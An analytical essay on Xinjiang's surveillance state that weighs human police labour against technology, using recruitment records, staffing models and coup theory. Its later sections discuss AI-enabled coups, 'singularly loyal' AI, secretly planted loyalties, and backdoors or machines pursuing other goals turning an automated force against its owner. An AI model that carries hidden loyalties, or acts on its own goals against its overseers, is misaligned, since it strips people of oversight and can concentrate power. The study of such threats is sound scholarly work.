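# Human labour in Xinjiang's surveillance state, and whether AI could replace it

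## Xinjiang's security build-up and the dispute over it

Xinjiang is a region of desert and steppe in the far north-west of China, bordering Central Asia. Its full name is the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region, after the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language and made up a little under half of its population in 2015. Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and other Turkic groups also live there, along with millions of Han, China's majority. In late 2016 the government began an unusually extensive security campaign against the region's Turkic Muslims, who numbered 13 million according to Human Rights Watch (2019). It covered the towns with cameras and checkpoints, pooled data on residents in a police system, and sent people whom officials judged untrustworthy to camps. It also hired police on a scale unprecedented in China. Observers still disagree about whether the campaign relied more on machines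 or on people, and the answer bears on the wider claim that AI will let rulers repress a population with few human agents.

### From the 2009 riots to the camps

The Qing empire conquered the region in 1758 and ran it largely through local elites. The Communist Party took over in 1949 and declared the region autonomous in 1955, but Han party officials kept control, according to China’s System of Oppression in Xinjiang (Millward and Peterson, 2020). State-sponsored settlement raised the Han share of the population from a few percent to at least rough parity with the indigenous peoples. Protest and repression recurred through the 1990s.

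On 5 July 2009 Uyghurs in Urumqi, the regional capital, marched to demand an investigation into the lynching of two Uyghur workers at a factory in southern China. Armed police broke up the march by force, and riots followed. According to Millward and Peterson, official statistics include nearly 200 Han dead but leave out the many Uyghurs whom police, soldiers and Han vigilantes killed over the next two days. Local forces could not restore order. Zenz (2018), a researcher on China's ethnic minorities, told the US Congress that Beijing had to fly in nearly 30,000 paramilitary and special police from 31 cities, and the regional government then doubled its security recruitment. So at least part of the lesson officials drew was that they had too few men.

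Four attacks on civilians took place in 2013 and 2014: a car attack in Beijing, a mass stabbing at Kunming railway station, and two bombings in Urumqi. In May 2014 Xinjiang's party secretary, Zhang Chunxian, declared a "People's War on Terror". That year the Party made "stability maintenance" its main aim in the region, ahead of economic growth. Cameras, data systems and new kinds of police job date from this period or earlier.

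Zhang's successor, Chen Quanguo, arrived from Tibet in August 2016. He brought the convenience police station, which he had used there. Each is a small street-corner post from which police patrol and check one zone. Zenz found one every 300 to 500 metres in the densest parts of Urumqi and Kashgar. Chen's government advertised about 100,000 security jobs in his first year.

Mass internment began in the spring of 2017. Millward and Peterson estimate that the authorities detained 5 to 15 percent of the Muslim population without trial, more of them in the south and more men than women. A leaked June 2018 speech by the minister of public security supports a total of one to two million people, according to ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022), which puts the likely peak in 2018 and 2019. Prosecutors also charged more than 350,000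 people in the ordinary courts in 2017 and 2018 together, compared with fewer than 30,000 in each earlier year. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) later assessed the allegations and concluded that the abuses "may amount to crimes against humanity", according to International IDEA's *China* (2022).

### Beijing's account

The Chinese government describes the campaign as counter-terrorism and the camps as schools. Michael Clarke's *Turning ghosts into humans* (University of Technology Sydney, 2021) sets out the laws and official documents behind this position. An anti-terrorism law of December 2015 defined terrorism broadly. Regional rules of March 2017 listed fifteen signs of "extremist thinking", including face coverings and irregular beards. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said nearly 13,000 terrorists had been arrested since 2014. In another that August, it described the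 camps as vocational training centres that "educate and rescue" people infected with extremism, raise their incomes and remove the root causes of violence.

Millward and Peterson call the attacks of 2013 and 2014 unambiguous terrorism. The claim that the camps were for job training is much harder to defend. A leaked template for running the camps, signed by Chen's security chief, required detainees to spend at least a year in "concentrated educational transformation" and pass a strict test of political thinking before they could spend three to six months learning job skills. The detainees also included Uyghur intellectuals and party members who were plainly secular.

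Specialists disagree about why the leadership went so far. Leibold argues in *The Spectre of Insecurity* that irrational fears of instability and national break-up drove the policy. Millward and Peterson doubt that top leaders believed in the jihadi threat at all. The disagreement affects how to interpret the police numbers, because a frightened government may hire far more people than it needs.

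### The workforce

The regular force, the People's Police, ranked highest and has its own armed special units. The assistant police ranked below it. They were contract staff with lower entry requirements, and they made up most of the 2016–2017 recruits. They have no power of arrest, according to *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus, 2023), a guide to the region's forces (East Turkistan is the name many Uyghurs prefer). Their main work was to staff the convenience police stations, walk patrols and check identity cards. They also ran many of the checkpoints, which the anthropologist Darren Byler encountered every 200 metres in the tourist quarters of Kashgar in April 2018 (*From Xinjiang to Mississippi*, Transnational Institute, 2021). A separate paramilitary force, the People's Armed Police, also patrolled, but it was under military command and nobody outside the government knows its numbers.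 Civilians did surveillance work too. Grid management divides a town into small zones, each with assigned staff who watch and report on it. Urumqi had 6,281 such grids and an estimated 86,000 people involved in the work, including police and volunteers, or about 14 per grid. From 2014 the Party also sent some 200,000 cadres to visit households and report on them. Cadres are officials and state employees who carry out Party work, often outside their normal jobs. From October 2016 officials also had to stay regularly in Turkic Muslims' homes.

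### The equipment

Urumqi alone had more than 160,000 security cameras by 2016, and some of the region's cameras could recognise faces. Checkpoints read identity cards and compared faces with them. Some had "data doors", which resemble airport metal detectors and collect identifying numbers from the phones of people who walk through. Police also carried handheld scanners that could check a phone for as many as 53,000 banned files in less than two minutes, according to Byler's *The Xinjiang Data Police*, an account of one former assistant officer's work. The authorities collected fingerprints, iris scans, blood types and DNA from residents aged 12 to 65. Much of the data fed the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, the police system that pools data on Xinjiang's residents and sends officers notices, called flags, naming people to investigate. By 2018 nearly 1,400 companies were competing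 for surveillance contracts in the region.

### High-tech police state or old-style mass campaign

On one reading of the security build-up, machines carry out the surveillance and algorithms pick the suspects. Millward and Peterson call the surveillance "technologically-driven" and describe the IJOP as a system that predicts extremism and sorts people for prison, indoctrination or monitoring. Carrdus also writes of AI-driven "predictive policing". Clarke makes the strongest causal claim, that surveillance technology made the mass sorting of a population possible. His evidence includes a leaked Urumqi police database with some 250 million rows of reports, each giving the time, place and subject of an encounter. Officers with paper files probably could not have searched a database that large.

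Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, still emphasizes technology, writing that Chinese surveillance has evolved from grassroots control in the Mao era to an AI-enabled infrastructure of cameras, biometrics and predictive policing. Her study for C4ADS, a Washington research group, draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026) in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*.

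Others see the campaign in Xinjiang as labour-intensive and in the Party's old style, with technology as an aid. Zenz, in testimony drawn from a paper he wrote with James Leibold, said that official claims "overstate the capabilities of digital policing". People still watched the camera feeds, walked the patrols and searched the phones. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a study of the app through which officers use the IJOP, found that much of the system seemed to run on simple if-then rules, and that each flag meant laborious work for an official. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, concluded from the same findings that the process was "still manual and labor-intensive". The political scientist Minxin Pei makes a similar case for China as a whole.

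The Party may also want to rely on people, as Li argues in *The Human Level of China's Security State*. Li traces current policy to the "mass line", the Maoist practice of mobilising ordinary people to police and correct one another. On Li's account, Xi Jinping sees police, volunteers and grid staff as irreplaceable because they settle disputes and give the regime a human face. If that is right, better cameras would not make the Party want fewer staff. But Li's own observations come from Beijing, Shanghai and rural officials elsewhere. They may not apply to checkpoints in Kashgar, where the staff Uyghurs met were hardly acting as neighbourhood mediators.

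The two readings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they rest on different records. Kondi rightly values procurement files as evidence of the state's own decisions, but the files show what police bought much better than how well it worked or how many people it took to run. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), a study of some 76,000 procurement notices from across China, called the equipment's coordination "partial at best" and its efficacy uncertain. Zenz was also describing digital policing as it stood in 2018, and Human Rights Watch expected that the authorities might automate some of the data collection later, so neither finding settles what the system can do in 2026.

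Some observers emphasise both the technology and the labour behind it. Byler has described Xinjiang's surveillance system as perhaps the most sophisticated in the world, but he focuses on the more than 90,000 police contractors who fed it. In *Darren Byler on Life in Xinjiang, ‘China’s High-Tech Penal Colony’* (2021), The Diplomat's interview about his book on the camps, he calls the whole project a test of China's capacity for invasion and occupation, and occupations use many people whatever equipment they carry.

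### Three questions inside the dispute

Much of the argument conflates three questions that need different evidence: how many people the campaign used, whether it needed them, and whether they had to be loyal.

The number of security personnel is the easiest part of the build-up to study, though the usual figures are incomplete. Carrdus points out that the standard estimate of police per head of population leaves out the People's Armed Police, the separate forces of the state settlement corporation, and the ordinary government departments that helped with security. A full count would be higher, perhaps much higher.

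It is harder to establish how much labour was needed, because that depends on a comparison with something that did not happen. The mea­sure that matters is labour intensity, the amount of human work needed to keep a given number of people under a given degree of control. Headcount is a poor guide to it, partly because some of the hiring had other purposes. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, argue that well-paid police jobs for minority recruits were themselves a way of keeping the region stable. Some staff may also have been surplus. At the Beijing subway entrances that Li surveyed, around ten guards were doing the work of four.

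Technology can also change labour intensity in opposite directions. Under substitution, it does work that people used to do, so the same level of control takes fewer people. Urumqi employed about 1,000 people to watch its 160,000 cameras around the clock, which is 160 cameras per employee or, on three shifts, nearly 500 for each person on duty. No force could have posted a guard at every camera location. Under complementarity, technology makes human work more productive or creates more of it, and staff and equipment grow together. For example, an IJOP flag can send an officer to somebody's door. Both effects plausibly occurred in Xinjiang at once, so police numbers could have risen even if the technology saved labour.

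Baimurat, the Kazakh former assistant officer whom Byler interviewed, took the job for the salary. He came to regret it but stayed for a time because his superiors told recruits that they could not quit. He kept doing the work, watching his screens while under camera surveillance himself. If fear and supervision were enough to get most of the work done, a government could employ a very large number of enforcers without depending much on their loyalty.

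### Five tasks

Neither need nor loyalty has one answer for the whole workforce, because a camera operator and a camp guard do such different things. Enforcement work in Xinjiang divides into five tasks:

1. **Collecting data.** Cameras and scanners did part of this. Assistant police, grid staff and visiting cadres did the rest, often by asking questions and typing in the answers.
2. **Analysing it.** Somebody or something has to turn the records into a list of suspicious people. The IJOP did this at least in part, and how cleverly it did so is one of the main points in dispute.
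3. **Deciding whom to act against.** A flag was a reason to investigate. Sending a person to a camp took a further decision.
4. **Acting.** This means stopping, searching and detaining people. Baimurat's duties included shackling detainees and putting black hoods over their heads before a transfer to a camp.
5. **Persuading or indoctrinating.** Camp staff drilled detainees in politics and Mandarin and made them renounce Islam. Outside the camps, cadres moved in with families.

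## Why rulers need loyal enforcers, and how AI might change that

Rulers depend on other people to check identity cards, read informers' reports and clear protesters from squares. The loyalty problem is that these people have their own opinions, relatives and ambitions, and may shirk, lie, refuse orders, defect or turn on the ruler. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly through coups and uprisings. Their work is useful for thinking about Xinjiang because it separates several dangers that are all called disloyalty.

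### How enforcers let a ruler down

Most disloyalty is undramatic. An officer with orders to visit forty households a week may visit ten and make up the other thirty. His superiors can send an inspector, but the inspector can lie too. Local officials also tend to know things that the ruler does not. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025), a study of officials who receive repressive orders, describes some protests as "ungovernable", meaning that officials cannot control them with the tactics they have. When an official reports that he tried and failed to stop a protest, the ruler often cannot tell whether it was ungovernable or whether the official sympathised with the protesters and hardly tried. If the ruler punishes every failure, honest officials suffer for things they could not have prevented, but if he excuses failure, officials who want to disobey can do so without being punished.

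Open refusal is much more dangerous. Police and internal security agencies handle everyday repression in most dictatorships. But they lack the personnel, equipment and training to put down an uprising of several tens of thousands of people, as Svolik (2012) points out in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*. A dictator needs soldiers for that. When protests spread across Tunisia, President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali ordered the army to help his overwhelmed police. General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, refused, and Ben Ali fled the country in January 2011. In Libya and Syria, the army at first stayed loyal, and long, violent conflicts followed. Bahrain's monarchy survived with the help of 1,200 troops from Saudi Arabia, who presumably had fewer relatives among the protesters.

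In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, the AI researcher Tom Davidson summarises a theory of why soldiers obey, from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis each tries to join the side that will win. A regime that its own soldiers hate can therefore last for years if each soldier expects the others to obey, but it can collapse in a day if those expectations change. This is why coup plotters are so keen to capture the radio station. On this theory, a ruler needs much less devotion from his enforcers than one might think, as long as they expect one another to obey.

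The weapons and privileges that allow soldiers to crush a ruler's opponents also allow them to overthrow him. Svolik calls this a moral hazard, the economists' term for a situation in which one party can exploit an arrangement at another's expense. To guard against this, Ben Ali and his predecessor kept Tunisia's army small, badly equipped and out of politics. That protected them from their generals for decades, but it also left the army with no stake in Ben Ali's survival. When the police lost control, the army declined to help him.

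These dangers vary greatly across the workforce in Xinjiang. An assistant police officer at a checkpoint in Kashgar can doze, take a bribe or wave a neighbour through, but has no realistic way to overthrow the Communist Party, whereas a general might.

### A model of the ruler's bargain

Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, turned the military side of the problem into a formal model. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

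1. A ruler faces some level of threat from mass opposition and decides how far to rely on the army against it.
2. The more he relies on the army, the more money, weapons and freedom he has to give it. This makes him safer from crowds and gives the soldiers leverage over him.
3. The soldiers use that leverage to demand bigger budgets, immunity from prosecution or a say in policy. Behind the demand is a threat to intervene.
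4. The ruler concedes or defies them. He doesn't know for certain whether they would carry out the threat, and both sides would rather avoid an open confrontation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler loses 20 units of whatever he values if he concedes to the army and 100 if he loses office. He should then defy the army whenever he thinks the chance of a coup is below 20 percent. If the army is weak, that chance is close to zero, so he defies it and keeps office. If the army is very strong, the chance might be 60 percent, so he concedes and there is no coup. A coup is a real risk only when the army's strength is in between. At a 10 percent chance, for example, he is right to defy the army, but about one time in ten he loses office for it.

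Svolik therefore predicts that military intervention is most likely at intermediate levels of mass threat, and cross-country data on interventions support the prediction. Tunisia under Ben Ali was near the low end of that range. Cuba in 1936 was near the high end. When President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural schools, the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, had Congress impeach him, and the next president did as the army wished. Pakistan in the late 1990s was in the middle, although its government was elected. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif forced one army chief to resign in 1998, tried to dismiss the next in 1999, and lost office in a coup.

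Svolik lists the "labor-intensive nature" of armies among the things that make them indispensable to rulers who face mass unrest. If machines could do the soldiers' work, a ruler could keep the army weak, as Ben Ali did, without being as vulnerable to mass unrest as he was. But under the model, partial automation might be more dangerous than none for some rulers. A ruler who gives the army whatever it wants has little to fear from it. If he automates part of its work, he needs it less and has reason to start defying it, which puts him at risk of a coup.

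### Secret police and what they know

Rulers send in soldiers when prevention has failed, but they would much rather find the organisers of unrest early, which requires agents who know what ordinary people are doing. The political scientist Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that protecting against coups makes this harder. To prevent a coup, a ruler should split his security forces into rival agencies with no common authority and fill them with people from a group he trusts. Saddam Hussein, for example, ran several competing agencies and staffed his internal security services overwhelmingly with people from his home area around Tikrit. To prevent unrest, a ruler should instead build a single agency and recruit from the whole of society, so that its officers share information and understand the people they watch. A ruler cannot fully do both, a problem Greitens calls the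 coercive dilemma.

How a ruler organises the security force affects how much violence people suffer. Agents in a fragmented, exclusive force know little about the population, so they cannot pick out the few people who worry the regime. They also have social and material reasons to escalate violence. A unified, inclusive force has better intelligence and tends to rely on surveillance and early, targeted intervention.

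The choice also affects staffing, though perhaps less directly. By Greitens's figures, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one officer for every 166 people, or one agent for every 67 if informants are included. The Gestapo had one for every 2,000 people around 1940, and the Soviet Union one for every 5,830. These figures count internal security staff, so they can't be compared directly with Xinjiang's much broader police force. None of these regimes had anything like the IJOP, yet their staffing varied by a factor of 35. A large force may reflect how closely a regime chooses to watch people, regardless of the equipment available.

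AI could plausibly ease the coercive dilemma. If cameras, phone scanners and software supplied the intelligence, a ruler could fill his police with trusted outsiders and still know a good deal about the population. But an outsider can't learn from a list of phone calls which of two cousins the village listens to. Xinjiang's government in any case recruited many officers from the minorities it was policing, so its police were closer to Greitens's inclusive force than to a closed guard of loyalists.

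Secret police can also fail a ruler without plotting against him. Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model a ruler and the agency he pays to stop opponents from organising. The agency can enrich itself through "politics", using its influence to take a share of the ruler's spoils, or through "corruption", making money in ways that leave his spoils alone, such as taking bribes from the public. In the model, both the ruler and the agency do better when politics is the agency's only option, even though the agency then takes its share from the ruler. He is also more likely to stay in power. Dragu and Przeworski's explanation is that opportunities for corruption distort the agency's incentives to do its job. For instance, a hypothetical officer who can sell travel permits has a reason to sell one to somebody he should be watching.

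This gives even a very secure ruler a reason to want automation. Using face scanners shifts the opportunity to take bribes to the people who can delete entries from the database, and probably reduces how many people have that opportunity.

### The case that AI could replace supporters

The fullest statement of the claim that AI could replace the people rulers depend on is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and a workforce to produce. Because each group can withhold cooperation, power stays at least somewhat spread out. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do all of these jobs, and that its developers could make it "singularly loyal", meaning that it obeys one person or a small group. A leader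 would have to build loyalty into the AI only once, whereas he has to keep earning it from people.

A leader could therefore seize power without persuading anybody to help. After that, strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective because machines could replace the strikers. The leader could even replace any followers who had helped him. All the dangers described above would shrink, since nobody would be left to shirk, plot, take bribes or refuse to fire.

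Other writers apply the argument directly to repression. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator whose army and police are drones and robots that obey every order and suppress uprisings. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government today cannot badly mistreat the part of the population from which its security forces come, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and better surveillance might stop protests before they start.

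All this requires very capable AI. Forethought assumes systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can also do physical work, including through robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors considered this far beyond existing AI but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. Cost also matters. They cite a rough estimate of $18 an hour to run a humanoid robot, which might fall below $1 with mass production. Governments must also deploy the systems in their armies and ministries, because AI that can only plan a crackdown still depends on others to carry it out.

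Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default. They expect pressure in a democracy to make it follow the law. But they worry that a head of state might push for personal obedience anyway, that developers will struggle to specify what AI should do when laws and orders conflict, and that a war might rush everyone. An established autocrat faces fewer obstacles. Davidson told AXRP that the rulers of China and Russia have already completed perhaps half the steps or more, and that in China the result might look more like cementing the existing system than like a coup.

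The argument that control of a small force can be enough applies to coups, but not to policing a place like Xinjiang. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, and Davidson thinks that control of 10 percent of military AI could suffice if the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis. This is reasonable because a coup depends on what everybody expects to happen over a day or two. Policing millions of people is continuous work, so a government that automates 10 percent of its checkpoints still needs guards at the other 90 percent.

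### Doubts about the argument

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that machines can't be loyal, because AI agents only imitate feeling and ethics. A ruler can neither inspire them with honour and sacrifice nor make them suffer for disobedience, so on this view autonomous systems might undermine the regime that uses them. The lack of real feeling seems beside the point, because a ruler only needs a drone to obey him. The risk to the regime is a more serious objection. An unwilling conscript may still obey because he fears prison, but a machine that malfunctions or pursues some other goal has no such fear. The ruler has to get the training and testing right, because his only fallback is to switch the machine off.

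Forethought replies that its argument does not depend on whether AI is under control. A leader might wrongly believe that his systems are loyal, use them to take power, and lose it to them later. This reply supports the claim that other people are in danger, but it does less to show that an autocrat would take the risk. Davidson accepts that a president who knew his AI was unreliable would be unwise to give it an army. Many autocrats have survived by distrusting powerful subordinates, and they may distrust powerful AI as well, at least for jobs that involve weapons.

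It may also be hard to make so many machines loyal to one person. Davidson acknowledges that a real automated army would consist of hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that human contractors might notice anything suspicious in the designs. He was discussing a company that tries to plant loyalties secretly. A head of state would have an easier task because he could demand obedience openly, but the number of different systems would still be a problem. With so many suppliers in Xinjiang, even getting the equipment to work together must have been difficult.

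Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why a ruler's opponents wouldn't use AI of their own. Davidson answered that the government owns the robots and holds the legal authority. A dissident's AI can analyse the situation well, but it cannot run on a police drone without hacking it.

### The people who remain

The objection most relevant to Xinjiang is that an automated force would still depend on some people. Palladium's *War by Other Means*, an essay on automated combat, describes a military in which machines increasingly do the fighting while humans move into maintenance, refinement and training. Those humans would be few, and each might matter a great deal. If one of 3,000 checkpoint guards refuses to work, the others cover for him, but the system may stop if the person refusing is one of only ten who can change the targeting software. Worse, he may keep working and secretly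 remove his friends from the target list. Davidson thinks the people best placed to interfere with a robot army would be those involved in procurement and in setting up its software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise warns that insiders, backdoors or hackers could turn an automated force against its owner.

Svolik's reasoning leads to the same conclusion. Soldiers have leverage because the ruler cannot do without them. If he replaces them with a system that only a few engineers understand, those engineers might gain that leverage instead. They would then have a stronger veto over him than the one he automated his police to escape.

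There are several fairly good replies. Workers have leverage when they are hard to replace, not simply because their job is important. An engineer has little to bargain with if twenty colleagues could take over the work within hours. Ten engineers are also far easier to pay lavishly and watch constantly than 3,000 guards. Finally, engineers may be less likely to stop work out of sympathy, because they see only a fault report, whereas a soldier who refuses to fire can usually see the people in front of him.

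A ruler could also divide control. Forethought recommends that several officials approve important orders, that several independent suppliers provide military AI, and that separate teams handle different stages of its development. It proposes these rules to stop a leader from seizing power, but a leader could use some of them to stop his engineers from doing the same. However, any official whose approval is required can block an order, so a ruler who protects himself against each engineer this way may again depend on a group of supporters.

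The last reply is that AI could maintain and improve itself, so rulers would not need engineers either. Forethought expects AI to automate AI development eventually. But this requires more than automating checkpoints or patrols, and until it happens someone must still have administrator access. The objection therefore seems strong against partial automation but weak against full automation.

### Fewer agents and less dependence on loyalty

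The number of agents a ruler employs can change separately from how much the ruler depends on their loyalty. Suppose a government replaces 5,000 guards with an automated system and 50 administrators, each of whom can disable it. It has cut its staff by 99 percent but may still worry about the loyalty of the remaining 50. Suppose another government keeps all 5,000 guards but records every check, compares each guard's results with his colleagues' and sends an inspector when they differ. It has saved no labour and has probably hired some inspectors, but it can now get useful work from guards who dislike the government.

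Baimurat, the former assistant officer, worked under this kind of supervision. It helps prevent shirking and false reports, which are the most common failures. It helps less when the members of a unit agree to stop obeying, because supervisors can record a mutiny and still be unable to end it.

A ruler might want a small automated force in reserve in case the police refuse to clear a square. Singh's theory of expectations suggests why a small force could be enough. If every officer believes that machines will clear the square with or without him, refusal looks both dangerous and pointless. Even if the machines were never used and people still did nearly all the daily work, the ruler would depend less on their loyalty. This version of the replacement claim holds up best when automation is partial, but it requires the police to find the reserve credible.

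### A staffing example

The other question is how many agents a government needs. In this example, which uses invented round numbers, a government wants to control one million residents, and each of its agents works 160 hours a month.

- **Routine checks** take half an hour per resident. That comes to 500,000 hours, or 3,125 workers.
- **Review** comes next. The checks lead to flags on 1 percent of residents, or 10,000 people, and each flag takes two hours to review. That comes to 20,000 hours, or 125 workers.
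- **Action** follows for half of the flags. Officers spend 20 hours on each of these 5,000 cases, finding people, questioning them and perhaps detaining them. That comes to 100,000 hours, or 625 workers.

The government needs 3,875 workers in all. If it bought software that reviewed flags perfectly without human help, that software might be the most advanced AI in the system, but it would eliminate only 125 jobs, about 3 percent of the total.

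Suppose instead that the government buys gates and scanners, which could be quite ordinary technology, to take over 90 percent of the routine checks. The workforce falls to about 1,063, because routine checks took up nearly all the working hours.

The saving may not last, because machines that check everybody all the time will probably flag more things as suspicious. If the number of flags doubles, the work of reviewing and acting on them doubles too, and the government needs about 1,813 workers.

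| Case | Routine checks | Review | Action | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 3,125 | 125 | 625 | 3,875 |
| Review automated | 3,125 | 0 | 625 | 3,750 |
| 90% of checks automated | 313 | 125 | 625 | 1,063 |
| 90% of checks automated, flags double | 313 | 250 | 1,250 | 1,813 |

If flags rose to nearly five times their original number, the government would need all 3,875 workers again, but they would be acting against 23,750 people a month instead of 5,000. Someone who counted only police would see no change and might conclude that the scanners had saved no labour.

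The government might also use its savings to cover more people. With 90 percent of checks automated and the flag rate back at 1 percent, it could cover four million residents with 4,250 workers. That is more staff than it started with, but only about one for every 1,000 residents, compared with nearly four before. So to tell whether Xinjiang's cameras saved labour, we need to know what the staff did and how many people they covered.

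The example leaves out the people who install, repair and update the machines, so in that respect it overstates how much labour automation saves. It also assumes that a flag always leads to the same amount of work, but officers with too many flags would probably put less work into each one.

Automation also raises the share of workers whose job is to go after people, from about one in six to nearly six in ten when 90 percent of checks are automated. If flags then double, the government needs 1,250 of these officers, twice as many as at the start. A government could therefore cut its security workforce by more than half and still need more officers it can trust to make arrests, since these officers meet the people they detain and can warn them or let them go.

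## Recruitment records: how many people were hired

Xinjiang's government does not publish the number of police it employs, but it has advertised most of its public jobs online since 2006, so the standard figures come from counting adverts. For *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*, Zenz and Leibold (2017) collected adverts from hundreds of regional websites and recorded the number and type of posts in each, along with the requirements for applicants. They then published two more versions of the study, and some of the numbers changed between versions.

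### The adverts

Xinjiang had few police by Chinese standards in the early 2000s and advertised only about 450 police jobs a year. It advertised 17,352 security posts from 2009 to 2011, and later more than 10,000 in some single years. Zenz (2018), in *China’s Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, counted 100,680 security posts advertised in the first 12 months under Chen Quanguo, of which 97,629 were for police. The region had advertised 64,505 security posts in the previous ten years. The South China Morning Post's *Xinjiang’s police hiring binge comes from party boss’s Tibet playbook* (2017) puts the number of posts advertised in 2016 at about 1,600 before Chen took over and some 30,000 in the last four months of the year.

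According to Zenz, 86 percent of the "new hires" were assistant police. The phrase is misleading because the figure is a share of the posts the government advertised, and the government did not fill them all.

*Chen Quanguo*, which the same two researchers wrote for China Brief in September 2017, gives an earlier, lower count of 90,866 security posts, 95 percent of them for assistants. That count ran from August 2016 to July 2017 and left out adverts for fewer than 50 posts. The later count runs to August 2017 and probably includes some of the smaller adverts. The number of assistant posts is almost the same in both, at about 86,300 (95 percent of 90,866) in the earlier count and about 86,600 (86 percent of 100,680) in the later one. Nearly all of the 9,800 extra posts were therefore for regular police and other staff, unless the researchers also reclassified some jobs.

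### Duties and pay

Zenz says the adverts confirm that assistants spent most of their time on patrols, often in 24-hour shifts, and at checkpoints. He told the South China Morning Post that assistants kept watch on the ground and called in the special police if they found anything. Of the five tasks, they were mostly doing data collection and the milder kinds of acting, such as stopping people and searching their phones. Hardly any of their work was analysis, so software for picking suspects could have replaced few of them.

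Some assistant police did harsher work than the adverts described. Zenz (2022) found in *The Xinjiang Police Files* that the 2018 budget of Qira county, in southern Xinjiang, assigned 810 assistant police, 31 percent of the county's total, to its camps.

The advertised pay was good. It averaged about 4,700 yuan (roughly $680) a month in 2017, according to China Brief. This was 13 percent below the average in public institutions and larger companies, but about 50 percent above the average in smaller private businesses. Most posts required only a middle or high school education. In March 2017 the city of Kashgar advertised for 3,000 men aged 18 to 35, offering at least 5,000 yuan a month, a monthly "stability" allowance of 500 yuan, and free room and board. The average salary in the city was about 4,500 yuan.

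Many recruits seem to have received much less than advertised. In Radio Free Asia's *Han Chinese offered triple salary of Uyghurs in Xinjiang police recruitment drive* (2017), anonymous Uyghur officers reported monthly pay of 1,200 to about 2,600 yuan. One had expected 4,000 yuan and a day off after each 24-hour shift, but was getting 2,589 yuan and a meal allowance, and had not had a day off in nearly three months. These were only a handful of officers, and pay may have improved later. The Taipei Times (2019) gave a figure of 4,100 yuan, almost as much as police earned in major cities. But for both pay and headcount, adverts are clearly better evidence of what the government wanted than of what it delivered.

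### How Xinjiang compared with other provinces

Between January and September 2017, Xinjiang advertised 69,667 assistant police posts, or 300.8 per 100,000 residents. The figure was 7.5 in Fujian, 7.4 in Guangdong and 3.5 in Zhejiang. Relative to population, Xinjiang advertised about 40 times as many posts as Guangdong, a rich coastal province with over 100 million people.

The comparison covers only nine months of recruitment, so it does not show that Xinjiang had 40 times as many police. A province that had built up its force years earlier would have had little reason to advertise, and Guangdong may be such a case. Zenz and Leibold described Xinjiang's earlier hiring as partly an effort to catch up with the coast, where small neighbourhood police posts had been common since the mid-2000s. Comparing the forces themselves requires an estimate of how many police Xinjiang had.

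### From adverts to officers

Zenz put the total at 112,886 police in 2017, or 478 per 100,000 people. The calculation goes as follows:

1. **Start with the force in 2007.** China had roughly 1.75 million police that year. At the national rate Xinjiang would have had about 28,600, but an earlier scholar had judged that its rate was only 60 to 80 percent of the national one. Taking 75 percent gives 21,480.
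2. **Add up the adverts since then.** Xinjiang advertised 45,056 police posts from 2006 to the summer of 2016 and 97,629 in Chen's first year, or 142,685 in all. Subtracting the 2,646 posts from 2006 and 2007, which the starting figure already covers, leaves 140,039.
3. **Allow for unfilled posts.** If 75 percent found a recruit, the government hired 105,029 people.
4. **Allow for departures.** The starting force plus the recruits comes to 126,509. Each year 3 percent retire, die or leave for other reasons, which over the decade removes about 13,600 people and leaves 112,886.
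5. **Divide by the population**, which was about 23.6 million.

The starting figure has little effect on the result. If Xinjiang's police rate in 2007 was 60 percent of the national rate, the final estimate falls by only about 13 per 100,000. The 3 percent departure rate seems low for a job with 24-hour shifts and missing wages, although superiors reportedly threatened assistants who tried to resign. The 75 percent hiring rate is by far the most important assumption, because Chen's first year accounts for 70 percent of all posts.

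Reported hiring rates vary widely. China Brief reports that Urumqi filled 90 percent of its convenience police station posts in 2016, while similar intakes elsewhere in 2017 filled only 38 to 41 percent. Nine assistant police intakes from 2016 filled an average of 86 percent of their posts, and twelve from 2017 filled 63 percent, which suggests the government was running out of applicants.

Here is how the estimate changes if only the hiring rate for Chen's posts changes and everything else stays the same:

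| Share of Chen's police posts filled | Total police | Per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78,700 | 333 |
| 63% | 101,200 | 428 |
| 71% | 109,000 | 461 |
| 75% | 112,900 | 478 |
| 86% | 123,600 | 523 |

The 71 percent row is probably the best guess. A little over a third of the posts in Chen's first 11 months dated from 2016 and the rest from 2017. Weighting the two samples of assistant intakes by those shares gives about 71 percent, so the original assumption of 75 percent was slightly high but reasonable. The 40 percent row is pessimistic because it applies the worst intakes to the whole year. It may also be too low because the count excludes notices that only re-advertised unfilled posts, and some posts left unfilled in March, for example, may have been filled in June.

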